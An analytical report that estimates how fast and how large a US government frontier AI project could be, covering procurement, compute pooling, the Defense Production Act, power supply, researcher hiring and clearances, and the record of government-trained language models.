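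The procurement rules have become shorter. In April 2025, President Trump ordered a rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a rulebook of about 2,000 pages, and agencies began to use the new text later that year. The rewrite removes many rules that Congress never required, but it can't remove those required by law, including a 1984 requirement for open competition in most purchases. Officials can limit competition for urgent needs or national security, but a losing bidder can still challenge the award. The Government Accountability Office has up to 100 days to decide the challenge, and the agency normally has to stop work in the meantime.

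### A rough timetable for a new project

Suppose a president decided in January 2027 to build a large AI data center with chips already on sale. On the ordinary route, Congress would probably approve the first money between January and March 2028. The agency could take bids while it waited, then sign a contract three to six months after the money arrived. On the emergency route, Congress would pass a supplemental appropriation within two months, and the agency would use an other transaction agreement. Both estimates assume that construction goes as fast as at Abilene and that nobody sues.

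| | Ordinary route | Emergency route | Company with money in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | 12–14 months | 1–2 months | none |
| Contract | 3–6 months | 3 months | none |
| First buildings | 15 months | 15 months | 15 months |
| Total | 30–35 months | 19–20 months | 15 months |

Delays matter because private data centers keep getting larger. If the largest private AI data center kept doubling in capacity every seven months, a government site designed to match it but opened four or five months late would have a little under two-thirds of the private site's capacity. A government site that opened 15 to 20 months late would have between a seventh and a quarter.

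The emergency route is fast enough to keep a government project near the frontier, but it depends on Congress acting as it did in March 2020 and on finding a site with enough electricity. Berg and Ho cite an earlier estimate that a power plant larger than three gigawatts takes about five years to build, though they expect strong government backing to shorten that considerably.

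## How much could a government add by pooling computers and using its legal powers?

A government that cannot wait two years for a new data center could take over computers that companies already run. This pooling moves existing chips to one user and leaves fewer for everyone else, whereas expansion adds chips the country would not otherwise have. In the best-known estimate of what an American national project could achieve, nearly all of the gain comes from pooling.

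### Epoch AI's estimate

In July 2025, Berg and Ho asked how large a training run the United States could finish by the end of 2027. They imagined a project, started by the government, that would combine the private sector's AI resources and spend as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo-era NASA did. They assumed ample money and political support, which left only physical limits such as chips and power. They did not recommend such a project or predict one.

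Their first calculation starts from the NASA-sized budget of $244 billion a year for three years. They set aside 20% for costs other than hardware:

$244 billion × 0.8 ≈ $195 billion a year

Each dollar buys about 30% more computing power every year, so they counted the second year's money 1.3 times and the third year's 1.3² times:

$195 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.69) ≈ $779 billion of hardware at 2025 prices

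An H100 provided about 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP per second for each dollar of its price, in 16-bit arithmetic:

779 × 10^9 × 2.2 × 10^10 ≈ 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP per second

The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

1.7 × 10^22 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP

Finally, the chips reach only 40% of their peak speed, but they work twice as fast if the developers use 8-bit arithmetic:

1.5 × 10^29 × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

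The second calculation starts from the chips that companies would buy anyway. Berg and Ho used Nvidia's revenue and the American share of the world's AI compute to estimate that the AI hardware in the United States was worth about $99 billion in 2025, after depreciation. They expected companies to add an average of $230 billion a year. That would give the country about 27 million H100-equivalents, and a project that used them all for 100 days could reach about 3 × 10^29 FLOP.

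They estimated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average demand of 5.7. They assumed a single site, which is the hardest case to supply with power, and still thought it feasible. Power companies were already planning 8.8 gigawatts of new gas plants for 2027. Building 7.4 gigawatts of capacity might cost about $8 billion, so the project could afford to pay extra to build faster. It could also enlarge the Abilene campus or a similar site at Homer City, Pennsylvania, and draw on nearby power plants.

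Berg and Ho concluded that a national project could complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, which they estimated was about two years ahead of the existing trend. The run would be about 500 times the size of the one used for xAI's Grok 3, the largest at the time, and 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's.

They also gave reasons for doubt. A war over Taiwan might persuade a government to start such a project, but it would also cut off the supply of chips. Developers have to test their methods in a series of smaller training runs before a very large one, and more money can't shorten that series much. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for example, took longer and needed more work than expected.

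### The estimate at the end of 2026

Companies have bought AI chips faster than Berg and Ho expected. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the total bought worldwide tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, and similar growth was likely in 2026. Even if the total only doubled in 2026, it would reach 40 million. The five largest hyperscalers, all American, would own about 28 million of those if they kept the 71% share that Epoch AI estimated for the end of 2025. Some of their data centers are abroad, but the private sector has probably come close to Berg and Ho's figure for 2027 a year early.

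The government has lost time, however. The spending calculation includes budgets for 2025, 2026 and 2027, and Congress provided nothing for the first two. The third year's money alone would support a run of

1.2 × 10^29 × 1.69 / 3.99 ≈ 5 × 10^28 FLOP.

A 100-day training run would have to start by 22 September 2027 to finish by the end of that year. Even with emergency funding, a project launched in January 2027 would not open its first buildings until August or September 2028. A run of this size in 2027 would therefore depend almost entirely on pooling existing computers.

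The other calculation needs two corrections. Berg and Ho don't show how they got from 27 million H100-equivalents to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. The assumptions in their first calculation give about 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP, which is very close to their final figure.

Their estimate of the power requirement looks much too low. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, 27 million would need 30 gigawatts. Newer chips are more efficient, but 27 million would still need 18 gigawatts at the rate of xAI's Colossus 2. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives over 10 gigawatts for 15 million, which also implies about 18 gigawatts for 27 million.

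Berg and Ho list 40% utilization among their assumptions for both speed and power. If they multiplied the power by 0.4, that would explain the difference, since 7.4 / 0.4 = 18.5. But a chip running at 40% of its peak speed still draws most of its full power.

If the project needed 18 gigawatts, the new gas plants planned for 2027 would cover only half of its demand. Enlarging Abilene to that size would take almost a tenth of Texas's generating capacity by Berg and Ho's method, instead of the 2% they calculated. At Homer City, the project would take more than a quarter of Pennsylvania's capacity.

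No single site will be nearly large enough by then anyway. At the growth rate Epoch AI has measured, the largest site would grow from Colossus 2's 1.4 million H100-equivalents to about 4 million by September 2027, roughly a seventh of what the run would need. A project could spread the run over many sites, where the chips already have power, but no developer has announced a run near that scale.

The two-year lead is also uncertain. If the largest training runs grow fourfold each year from Grok 3, they would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in the summer of 2029. Epoch AI now estimates growth of about fivefold a year, which would move that date up to around the end of 2028. The project's lead would then be only about a year, even if it met the original deadline.

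### Whose computers would the project take?

Pooling could help a single project so much because the chips are divided among many users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The five best-supplied developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the frontier divisions of Google and Meta) probably had less than half between them. The table is based on an assumed 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, fewer than had been bought, because data centers need time to install chips.

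| Pool at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Compared with OpenAI alone |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | under 4 million | about 2 times |
| These three plus Google's and Meta's frontier divisions | about 6 million | 3 to 4 times |
| All AI chips of the five largest hyperscalers | about 11 million | almost 7 times |

Berg and Ho estimated that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, which they considered worth about a year of progress. To get that much in 2025, the government would have had to take chips from businesses unrelated to frontier AI.

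A project that pooled only the labs' computers would hurt the labs' customers first, and the labs would lose revenue that helps pay for more chips. If the government kept the labs' services running, it would have less computing power left for training than the table shows.

A larger pool would affect many other businesses. Epoch AI doesn't have a full breakdown of the remaining compute, but the likely users include smaller model developers, companies that run freely downloadable models, and researchers in biology and robotics. Google planned to give slightly more than half of its machine-learning compute to its cloud business in 2026. In mid-2025, Meta used roughly half of its AI chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show people. It credits these systems with much of a 5% rise in the time people spend on Facebook and a 30% rise in the time they spend on Instagram videos. Without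 them, Meta would earn less from the advertising that pays for its data centers.

A government could avoid some of the conflict by renting. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. An Apollo-sized budget of $132 billion would pay for almost nine such deals. But chips were already scarce, and the hourly price of renting one had risen by about 30% by May. Customers with long-term contracts would want compensation. The leading labs are also gathering more of the world's compute, which limits how long the advantage of pooling would last.

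### How much could new spending add?

Epoch AI expected worldwide AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. An Apollo-sized project would raise that by at most 13%, and a NASA-sized one by about 26%. But if the world's stock of AI compute only doubled in 2026, 13% of the new chips would still be about 2.6 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

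However, extra money buys extra chips only if manufacturers can make more. Otherwise, the government would be outbidding Microsoft or Meta for next year's chips, which would be another form of pooling.

### Is the Defense Production Act in force?

An AI project could use the Defense Production Act for both priority orders and public financing, but the Act's main powers expire unless Congress renews them. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reported that the president signed a stopgap budget law in early September 2026. That law extended the powers for as long as the stopgap lasts, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A* (2026). They were therefore still in force in early December but due to expire with the government's funding on 11 December.

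The Act has lapsed before, most recently in October and November 2025, as the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense notes. During a lapse, agencies cannot give priority status to new or existing contracts. The law firm Haynes Boone argues that agencies may still be able to place new orders under priority contracts signed before the lapse. An AI project could protect itself by signing a broad priority contract with each major supplier early.

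A bill to renew the Defense Production Act until September 2031 passed a House committee by 41 to 0 in April 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the bill would also restrict priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The present law requires only that the president consider the orders necessary for national defense, though under the bill a president could still declare an emergency over AI.

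### Priority orders

When a federal agency gives an order priority status, the supplier generally has to accept it and deliver it on time, even if other customers have to wait. It passes the same status on to the companies that sell it parts. The supplier still gets paid, and the law protects it from customers who sue over the delay. The first Trump administration and the Biden administration used these powers for Covid vaccine contracts. During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project used a similar "AAA" rating to get scarce materials ahead of other military programs.

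A government AI project could use priority orders under the Defense Production Act to move ahead of the hyperscalers in Nvidia's queue. It could also place a priority order with Amazon or Microsoft for computing services. This might be the closest thing to pooling that current law allows, since the company would keep its data centers but have to serve the government first. The president can control the civilian distribution of a scarce material only after finding that defense needs can't otherwise be met without significant disruption and hardship. An order that took most of a cloud company's AI chips would go far beyond recent uses of the Act, and the company or its customers would probably go to court.

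The government cannot use the Act to take the chips, because Congress let the Act's power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. This contradicts Berg and Ho, who write that the Act can be used to requisition power plants and other resources. Confiscating AI companies, as Spencer Ackerman proposed, would need a different law.

### Public money for factories

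The Act also allows loans, loan guarantees, subsidies and promises to buy a factory's future output. Donald Trump announced on 22 October 2026 that his administration would use the Act to spend $150 million on gasoline and diesel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026). Experts doubted that this would lower fuel prices much. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes another payment that month, for a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York.

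Funding under the Act is too small to build a frontier AI project. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the Act's activities since fiscal 2020, about a tenth of what an Apollo-sized project would spend in one year. The Pentagon requested $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027, much of it for chemicals, minerals and munitions. Purchases and subsidies that total more than $50 million for one industrial shortage normally need an act of Congress, though the president can waive this limit in a national emergency.

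President Trump used the Defense Production Act for energy on 20 April 2026. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Invokes War Powers, Issues Determinations on Energy Grid* (2026) lists five decisions, known as determinations, that waive the usual requirements so that the Department of Energy can finance grid equipment, gas, coal, oil and large energy projects. According to Foley & Lardner's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy* (2026), the determinations make it easier for the department to support projects later but do not require companies to do anything. A government AI project could benefit from a new transformer factory, but it would have to share the output with the country's electric utilities unless it also used priority orders.

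### Emergency electricity orders

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order a power plant to run during an emergency. In May 2025, eight days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, Secretary Chris Wright used the law to keep it open, and he later renewed the order. Campbell can produce about 1.4 gigawatts, enough for the largest AI site operating in late 2026.

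An order of this kind works within days because the plant already exists. If it conflicts with environmental law, it lasts up to 90 days, but the secretary can renew it. Customers on the regional grid usually pay the extra cost. The power goes to the whole grid, and the secretary's legal authority to reserve it for one data center is less certain. These orders could help a project through a shortage, but they would be a weak basis for powering a site that has to run for years.

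The Department of Energy could also help supply a project's electricity without waiting for the Pentagon to act. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play*, an executive order in March 2026 gave the department the power to use the Defense Production Act's priority rules for energy needs. It could put the project's orders for turbines and transformers ahead of other customers' orders.

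### Federal land, permits and local votes

The government can also supply land. In October 2025, the Air Force invited companies to propose data centers on more than 3,000 acres at five of its bases. The Department of Energy had already offered four sites. An agency that already owns the land can start planning without first buying it from dozens of owners.

Agencies can greatly shorten environmental reviews. In April 2025, the Interior Department adopted emergency procedures that cut some reviews for energy and mining projects to 14 days. The following month, it approved the Velvet-Wood uranium mine in Utah after an 11-day review. The mine was a relatively easy case because the company planned to reopen old underground workings. A data center that draws a gigawatt and needs new gas plants would affect many more people, and a judge could stop the work if the agency had overlooked something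 important.

Companies also have to win over local communities, which has become harder. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, by CNBC's count. They sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) identifies Harwood, North Dakota, as the one exception and cites concerns over electricity bills and water and air pollution.

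A federal project would have an advantage over companies because local zoning rules generally do not bind the federal government on its own land. The project would still need transmission lines, gas pipelines and often water from the surrounding area. If residents thought it was raising their bills, they would complain to their members of Congress, who vote on its budget.

### What the government could not produce quickly

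Advanced chip factories take years to build, even with generous subsidies. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's AI chips, announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024. When it started making Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona in 2025, it still had to send them to Taiwan for advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory with very dense connections.

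Packaging may matter more than chip factories in the short run. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, expected packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit AI chip production through 2027. High-bandwidth memory is made of stacked chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. TSMC handles most of the packaging, and SK Hynix of South Korea had about 60% of the high-bandwidth memory market. Dean thought packaging and memory production would each grow by about 65% a year. He expected factory capacity to become the main limit after 2027 and slow growth in chip production to about 25% a year.

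American priority orders cannot compel factories in Taiwan or South Korea. The government could make Nvidia deliver its finished chips to the project first, but that would change who gets the chips, not how many are made. To get more chips made, the United States would need its allies' cooperation and would have to finance new production lines one or two years before it needed them.

However, Dean's forecast of 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025 was slightly lower than Epoch AI's later count. Manufacturers responded to private orders faster than he had predicted, so they might respond quickly to government orders too. They would want some assurance that the orders would continue, which a government whose budget expires every autumn would struggle to give.

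Gas turbines have a long waiting list. GE Vernova, one of the three main manufacturers of large turbines, expected to end 2025 with about 80 gigawatts of orders and reservations, or roughly four years of production at the rate it planned for 2026. If the government put an 18-gigawatt AI project first, the project would take almost a year of the company's output, and utilities in the United States and abroad would wait longer.

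Berg and Ho cite Egypt as evidence that a determined government can build power plants much faster than usual. Siemens and its partners completed three gas plants there in 2018, with a total capacity of 14.4 gigawatts, about three years after signing the contracts. That pace would be very useful to an AI project, but Siemens had turbines to sell when Egypt ordered them. An American project would have to take turbines from customers who had ordered earlier.

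Large transformers, which change the voltage between power lines and a data center, are also scarce. The research firm Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for one at about two and a half years in mid-2025. President Biden invoked the Defense Production Act for transformers in June 2022, and President Trump did so again in April 2026. ENR, a construction magazine, reported that month that federal officials still cited shortages and long waits. Manufacturers need special steel, skilled workers and large factories to make more transformers. Until they can, a project that gets its transformers early will make a utility or another data center wait longer.

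## Could a government hire and keep the researchers?

A president can order a chipmaker to serve the government first, but the government would have to persuade researchers to join. Aschenbrenner's version of the project would need only a few hundred core researchers, far fewer people than a large national laboratory employs. But these researchers are among the best-paid employees in the world, and a large share come from abroad.

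### What each employer can pay

Federal law caps salaries on the general pay scale at a level of the Executive Schedule, the pay table for senior political appointees. OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026), from the government's personnel office, lists that level at $197,200. Once employees reach the cap, more experience doesn't raise their salary. In NRC's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026), which covers staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the last three steps of the top grade all pay $197,200.

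Agencies can pay senior scientists somewhat more. If an agency has a certified system for judging performance, the maximum salary for these posts is $228,000 and total annual pay is capped at $292,300 (Federal Register, 2026).

Frontier labs pay far more than the federal government. Anthropic's employee costs reached $1.7 billion in one quarter, or $107,000 per worker per month (Kabir, 2026). Two months of that spending per worker exceeds a year's salary at the top of the general federal scale. OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Companies offered the most sought-after experts hundreds of millions of dollars that year, and sometimes more than a billion, Joe Wilkins wrote for the news site Futurism.

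| Employer | Amount per person | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agency, general scale | up to $197,200 a year | Salary |
| Federal agency, senior scientist | up to $292,300 a year | Salary and bonuses |
| National laboratory contractor | about $670,000 a year | The most the government would repay in 2025 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | about $1.3 million a year | Average cost of an employee |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $1.5 million a year | Average stock award, without salary |
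| Leading labs' top offers, 2025 | hundreds of millions | Whole packages, often spread over several years |

The company averages cover all staff, including salespeople and lawyers, so researchers probably earn more. But much of their pay is stock, which can lose its value.

### Why contractor-run laboratories can pay more

Most scientists at a national laboratory work for the contractor that runs it, so federal pay tables don't apply to them. The contractor sets salaries by comparison with similar employers, and the Department of Energy reviews and reimburses them. A separate law limits how much of one person's pay the government will reimburse. The contractor can pay more from its own money, and agencies can make exceptions to the limit for scientists and engineers whose skills they can't get otherwise.

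In practice, the laboratories pay well below the limit. Livermore has typically advertised jobs for experienced AI researchers at about $150,000 to $270,000. A contractor-run project could offer several times as much without a new law, but that would still be far less than OpenAI pays.

The government could easily afford to close the pay gap. Paying 500 researchers $5 million each would cost $2.5 billion a year, less than 2% of an Apollo-sized budget. Congress could exempt the project from the pay limits, as it did for the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company whose chief executive has earned about $10 million a year. But in 2020, President Trump demanded a pay cut for the chief executive and removed the company's chairman, partly over the outsourcing of technology jobs to firms that employ foreign workers.

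A government project also has no shares to offer. Anthropic's shares have risen sharply since November, and employees who leave generally lose any shares they have yet to earn. But people who are already rich can afford to work for less, and the public offerings will make more people rich.

### Security clearances

A security clearance is an official decision that a person may see classified information. Much of the work at Argonne and Oak Ridge doesn't require one. A frontier AI project probably would, since its supporters want such a project partly to keep trained models away from foreign spies. It could classify only the models and its most valuable methods, but people would find it hard to improve the best model if they couldn't examine it.

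An applicant for a security clearance fills in a long form about relatives, foreign contacts, money and drug use. Investigators check the answers, and officials decide whether to grant the clearance. For defense contractors' staff, a Top Secret clearance takes an average of 243 days, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers: 20 days to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. A Secret clearance takes an average of 197 days. The Department of Energy decides its own cases, so its times may differ.

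The government-wide average for Top Secret is lower, at 205 days, according to Jones in *DCSA Processing Times*. ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026) explains that government-wide figures include a very large number of military recruits, so the contractor average is the better guide for a researcher from a private lab. The largest private AI data center more than doubles in capacity in eight months, at the rate Epoch AI has measured.

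About 80% of vetted workers start on a preliminary decision, before their vetting is finished, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), although only about half of agencies supplied data. The figure includes ordinary government jobs, and a preliminary decision doesn't necessarily give access to the most sensitive secrets. The main investigating agency's backlog grew from 98,000 cases in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the summer. A few hundred AI researchers would add almost nothing to that, so a president could have officials handle their cases first.

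The citizenship requirement is harder to work around. Normally only American citizens can hold a security clearance. Naturalized citizens qualify, though investigators look closely at their relatives and property abroad. An agency can give a non-citizen with rare skills a Limited Access Authorization, which covers specific information up to the Secret level, but not Top Secret information.

The rules are looser for unclassified work. Federal agencies generally have to hire citizens, but contractors at national laboratories can hire foreign nationals after a review. Since 2025, though, a law has generally barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia.

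### What a citizens-only rule would exclude

Frontier labs do not usually publish their researchers' citizenship. The best substitute comes from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), which used a sample of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Of those who worked at American institutions, 31% had taken their first degree in the United States, 27% in China, 11% in India, 11% in Europe and 20% elsewhere.

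If a first degree shows where someone comes from, about 69% of these researchers were of foreign origin. A citizens-only rule would exclude those who have not become Americans:

excluded share ≈ 69% × share of foreign-origin researchers without US citizenship

If half of them have since naturalized, the rule would exclude about 35% of the whole group. If only a quarter have, it would exclude 52%. The measure is imprecise because some students at American colleges are foreigners and some Americans study abroad. University researchers also differ from frontier lab staff.

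The 11 researchers Meta named when it announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025 were all immigrants, and seven were born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). Axios' *Immigrant founders are the norm in key U.S. AI firms* (2025) reported that immigrants founded or co-founded 25 of 42 leading American AI startups. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, about 70% of Silicon Valley's college-educated technology workers were born abroad, and non-citizens earn most American doctorates in AI-related fields. The doctorate figure is especially relevant to new hires because it measures citizenship rather than birthplace, and recent graduates have had little time to naturalize.

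A citizens-only rule would probably exclude between a third and a half of the AI researchers in the United States. The project could keep some of them by reserving unclassified work for them or by persuading Congress to speed up their citizenship.

Researchers turned away by a government project would mostly go to private labs. Sheehan and Zhuang found that of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025 and only ten had joined Chinese ones. But even a few departures can matter. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten, founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. The United States revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist in California, and deported him to China in 1955. He later led China's missile program.

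### Why scientists went to Los Alamos

Los Alamos recruited exceptional scientists without high pay, generally offering academics about what their universities had paid them. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, persuaded many of the world's best physicists to move to an isolated site in New Mexico where the army censored their mail.

The Manhattan Project also employed scientists from abroad, including some who were not yet American citizens. Hans Bethe, from Germany, ran the theoretical division, and Edward Teller, from Hungary, worked under him. Both had already become citizens, but the Italian physicist Emilio Segrè was leading a group at the laboratory before he became a citizen in 1944. Joseph Rotblat came with the British team while still a Polish citizen. The army could also speed up clearances. In July 1943, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, ordered officials to clear Oppenheimer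 despite his past links with Communists. Oppenheimer had by then been running the laboratory for months.

These choices carried some risk. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British citizen, and Theodore Hall, a young physicist from New York, both gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the bomb. A rule admitting only U.S. citizens would have kept out Fuchs but not Hall.

The war explains much of this success. Many of the émigrés had fled the Nazis and feared that Germany would build the bomb first. The main rival for physicists, the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also worked for the government, and wartime controls held down salaries in industry. Young men who weren't doing war work faced the draft, and the army assigned technically trained soldiers to Los Alamos. Physicists such as Bethe also didn't have to give up anything like the $1.5 million a year in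 stock that AI researchers can earn today.

Even then, the scientists set conditions. Oppenheimer had agreed that the scientists would become army officers, but Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher objected. Bacher accepted his job in a letter that would also serve as his resignation if the laboratory became military. The University of California ran it instead, which suggests that using a contractor may help a government recruit researchers for reasons other than pay.

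Keeping people became harder after the war. Most of the leading scientists went back to universities, and the staff fell from more than 3,000 to around 1,000, although the government still wanted more bombs. An AI project that started in peacetime would recruit in conditions closer to those of 1946 than those of 1943. A war over Taiwan, or a shared belief that China was about to win the AI race, might change that.

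### Would AI researchers work for the state?

No one seems to have surveyed frontier researchers on whether they would join a government-run AI project. The closest evidence comes from surveys about military work, which are several years old. In a small survey published in 2020, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that most of the American AI professionals who responded felt positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects. A larger 2019 survey of researchers who published at major AI conferences found strong opposition to work on lethal autonomous weapons but much less to work on military logistics. Researchers' willingness to join would thus depend heavily on what the project was for.

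Their behavior is mixed too. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video, and Google did not renew the contract. In June 2025, Meta's technology chief and OpenAI's product chief joined the Army Reserve as part-time officers. They kept their company jobs, so this is weak evidence that anyone would quit such a job to work for the government.

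Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has persuaded people to take large pay cuts. It hired its chief scientist from Google DeepMind and its chief technology officer from OpenAI, and has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000. But the institute appeals especially to people who worry about the dangers of AI, and some of them might refuse to help a government race to build it.

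The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, asked six professional forecasters and five policy experts about a large AI project managed directly by the government. They doubted it would be feasible, partly because AI talent is specialized and dispersed, according to *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), a Washington Examiner opinion piece by the economist Sebastien Laye. Laye says this confirmed that such a project was not feasible, but 11 people's opinions are too little evidence for that conclusion. He also writes that nearly all the leading research teams trace their origins to Google DeepMind and OpenAI. If so, the talent is concentrated enough for a government to reach much of it through a few companies.

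### If AI does the research

A project would need fewer researchers if AI did more of their work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measured how much the company's own researchers rely on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's estimate, agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so better agents may not explain the whole increase.

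The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. That is about three times the top salary on the general federal scale. Pay limits and visa rules don't apply to AI agents, and a government could spend this much on each of 1,000 researchers for less than 0.5% of an Apollo-sized budget. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount in return for three months of access to frontier agents.

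The remaining 60% would still matter a great deal. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference. Researchers told OpenAI that agents had poor research judgment. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they examined, but said agents had helped produce important insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. So for now, automation is better at replacing routine work than at replacing the few people whose judgment labs pay most for.

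AI already seems to speed up research substantially. Anthropic's AI capabilities have recently improved about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). It summarizes *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an outside evaluation group. The public version of METR's assessment lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping other AI developers. A new government project would also lack that information unless it could make Anthropic share its knowledge.

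Automation therefore helps a government that takes over a lab much more than one that starts from nothing. A takeover would give the government the lab's best AI agents, so the project could better withstand the loss of some staff. A new agency would have to rent agents from the companies it was trying to match, and might get only the models they had released. Those companies' terms generally forbid customers to use their models to develop competing ones, so the agency would need a special agreement to use them for its main task.

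## How good are the AI models that governments have trained themselves?

Several governments have already paid for their own language models. None was the best in the world when it came out, but all were trained with far less compute than the leading private models. The training compute figures in the table use the rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, except for Apertus, whose developers published their own estimate. The last column compares each training run with one of the largest private runs of its time.

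| Model | Sponsor | Computer | Parameters, tokens | Training FLOP | Share of a leading private run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, July 2022 | France | Jean Zay, 384 Nvidia A100s | 176 billion, 366 billion | 3.9 × 10^23 | 15% of Google's PaLM |
| Falcon-180B, September 2023 | Abu Dhabi | Amazon's cloud, up to 4,096 A100s | 180 billion, 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 | 19% of OpenAI's GPT-4 |
| AuroraGPT-7B, 2025 | US Department of Energy | Part of Aurora | 7 billion, 2 trillion | 8 × 10^22 | 0.02% of xAI's Grok 3 |
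| Apertus-70B, September 2025 | Switzerland | Alps, up to 4,096 Nvidia GH200s | 70 billion, 15 trillion | 6.7 × 10^24 | 1.7% of Grok 3 |

Training Apertus took less than twice as much compute as training Falcon had two years earlier. Over roughly the same period, the compute used in the largest private training runs grew about 20-fold.

### BLOOM and Falcon

BigScience, an international collaboration of hundreds of researchers, built BLOOM to give researchers a large model that they could download and study. The model covers 46 human languages. Training took three and a half months on Jean Zay, a supercomputer that the French government funds, according to *BLOOM* (2022). The computing grant was worth about €3 million.

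The BLOOM paper calls the model's performance competitive, which was reasonable compared with other models that anyone could download. But the best private model was far ahead. Three months before BLOOM's release, Google's PaLM had scored 69% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25%. BLOOM scored below 40% in outside tests.

Falcon-180B came much closer. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research body funded by the government of Abu Dhabi, developed it. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) ranks the model among the three best in the world, with GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2-Large. That ranking was generous, since Falcon scored about 70% on MMLU, while GPT-4 had scored 86% six months earlier and Anthropic's Claude 2, which the paper leaves out of its top three, had scored 78%. Falcon was roughly level with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first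 version of ChatGPT.

A new government institute came within about a year of OpenAI using a fifth of GPT-4's compute. It rented Amazon's chips, so it did not have to build a data center first. It used about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost $14 million to $28 million at $2 to $4 an hour.

Abu Dhabi did not try to keep up after that. The institute's next three generations of Falcon, released between May 2024 and May 2025, had at most 34 billion parameters. Meanwhile, Emirati investors have backed American labs such as OpenAI.

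### Apertus and the models with similar compute

Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, which runs the Alps supercomputer. Apertus is the most useful case for judging a public team's skill because companies have trained well-known models with about as much compute.

Meta's Llama 3.3, from December 2024, has the same number of parameters as Apertus and was trained on about as much text. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested both models in *Apertus* and found that Llama scored 87.5% on MMLU and Apertus 69.6%. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, also from December 2024, with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, half as much as Apertus, and 2,048 chips, half as many as Apertus used at its peak. DeepSeek reported an MMLU score of 88.5%, though its test settings were different.

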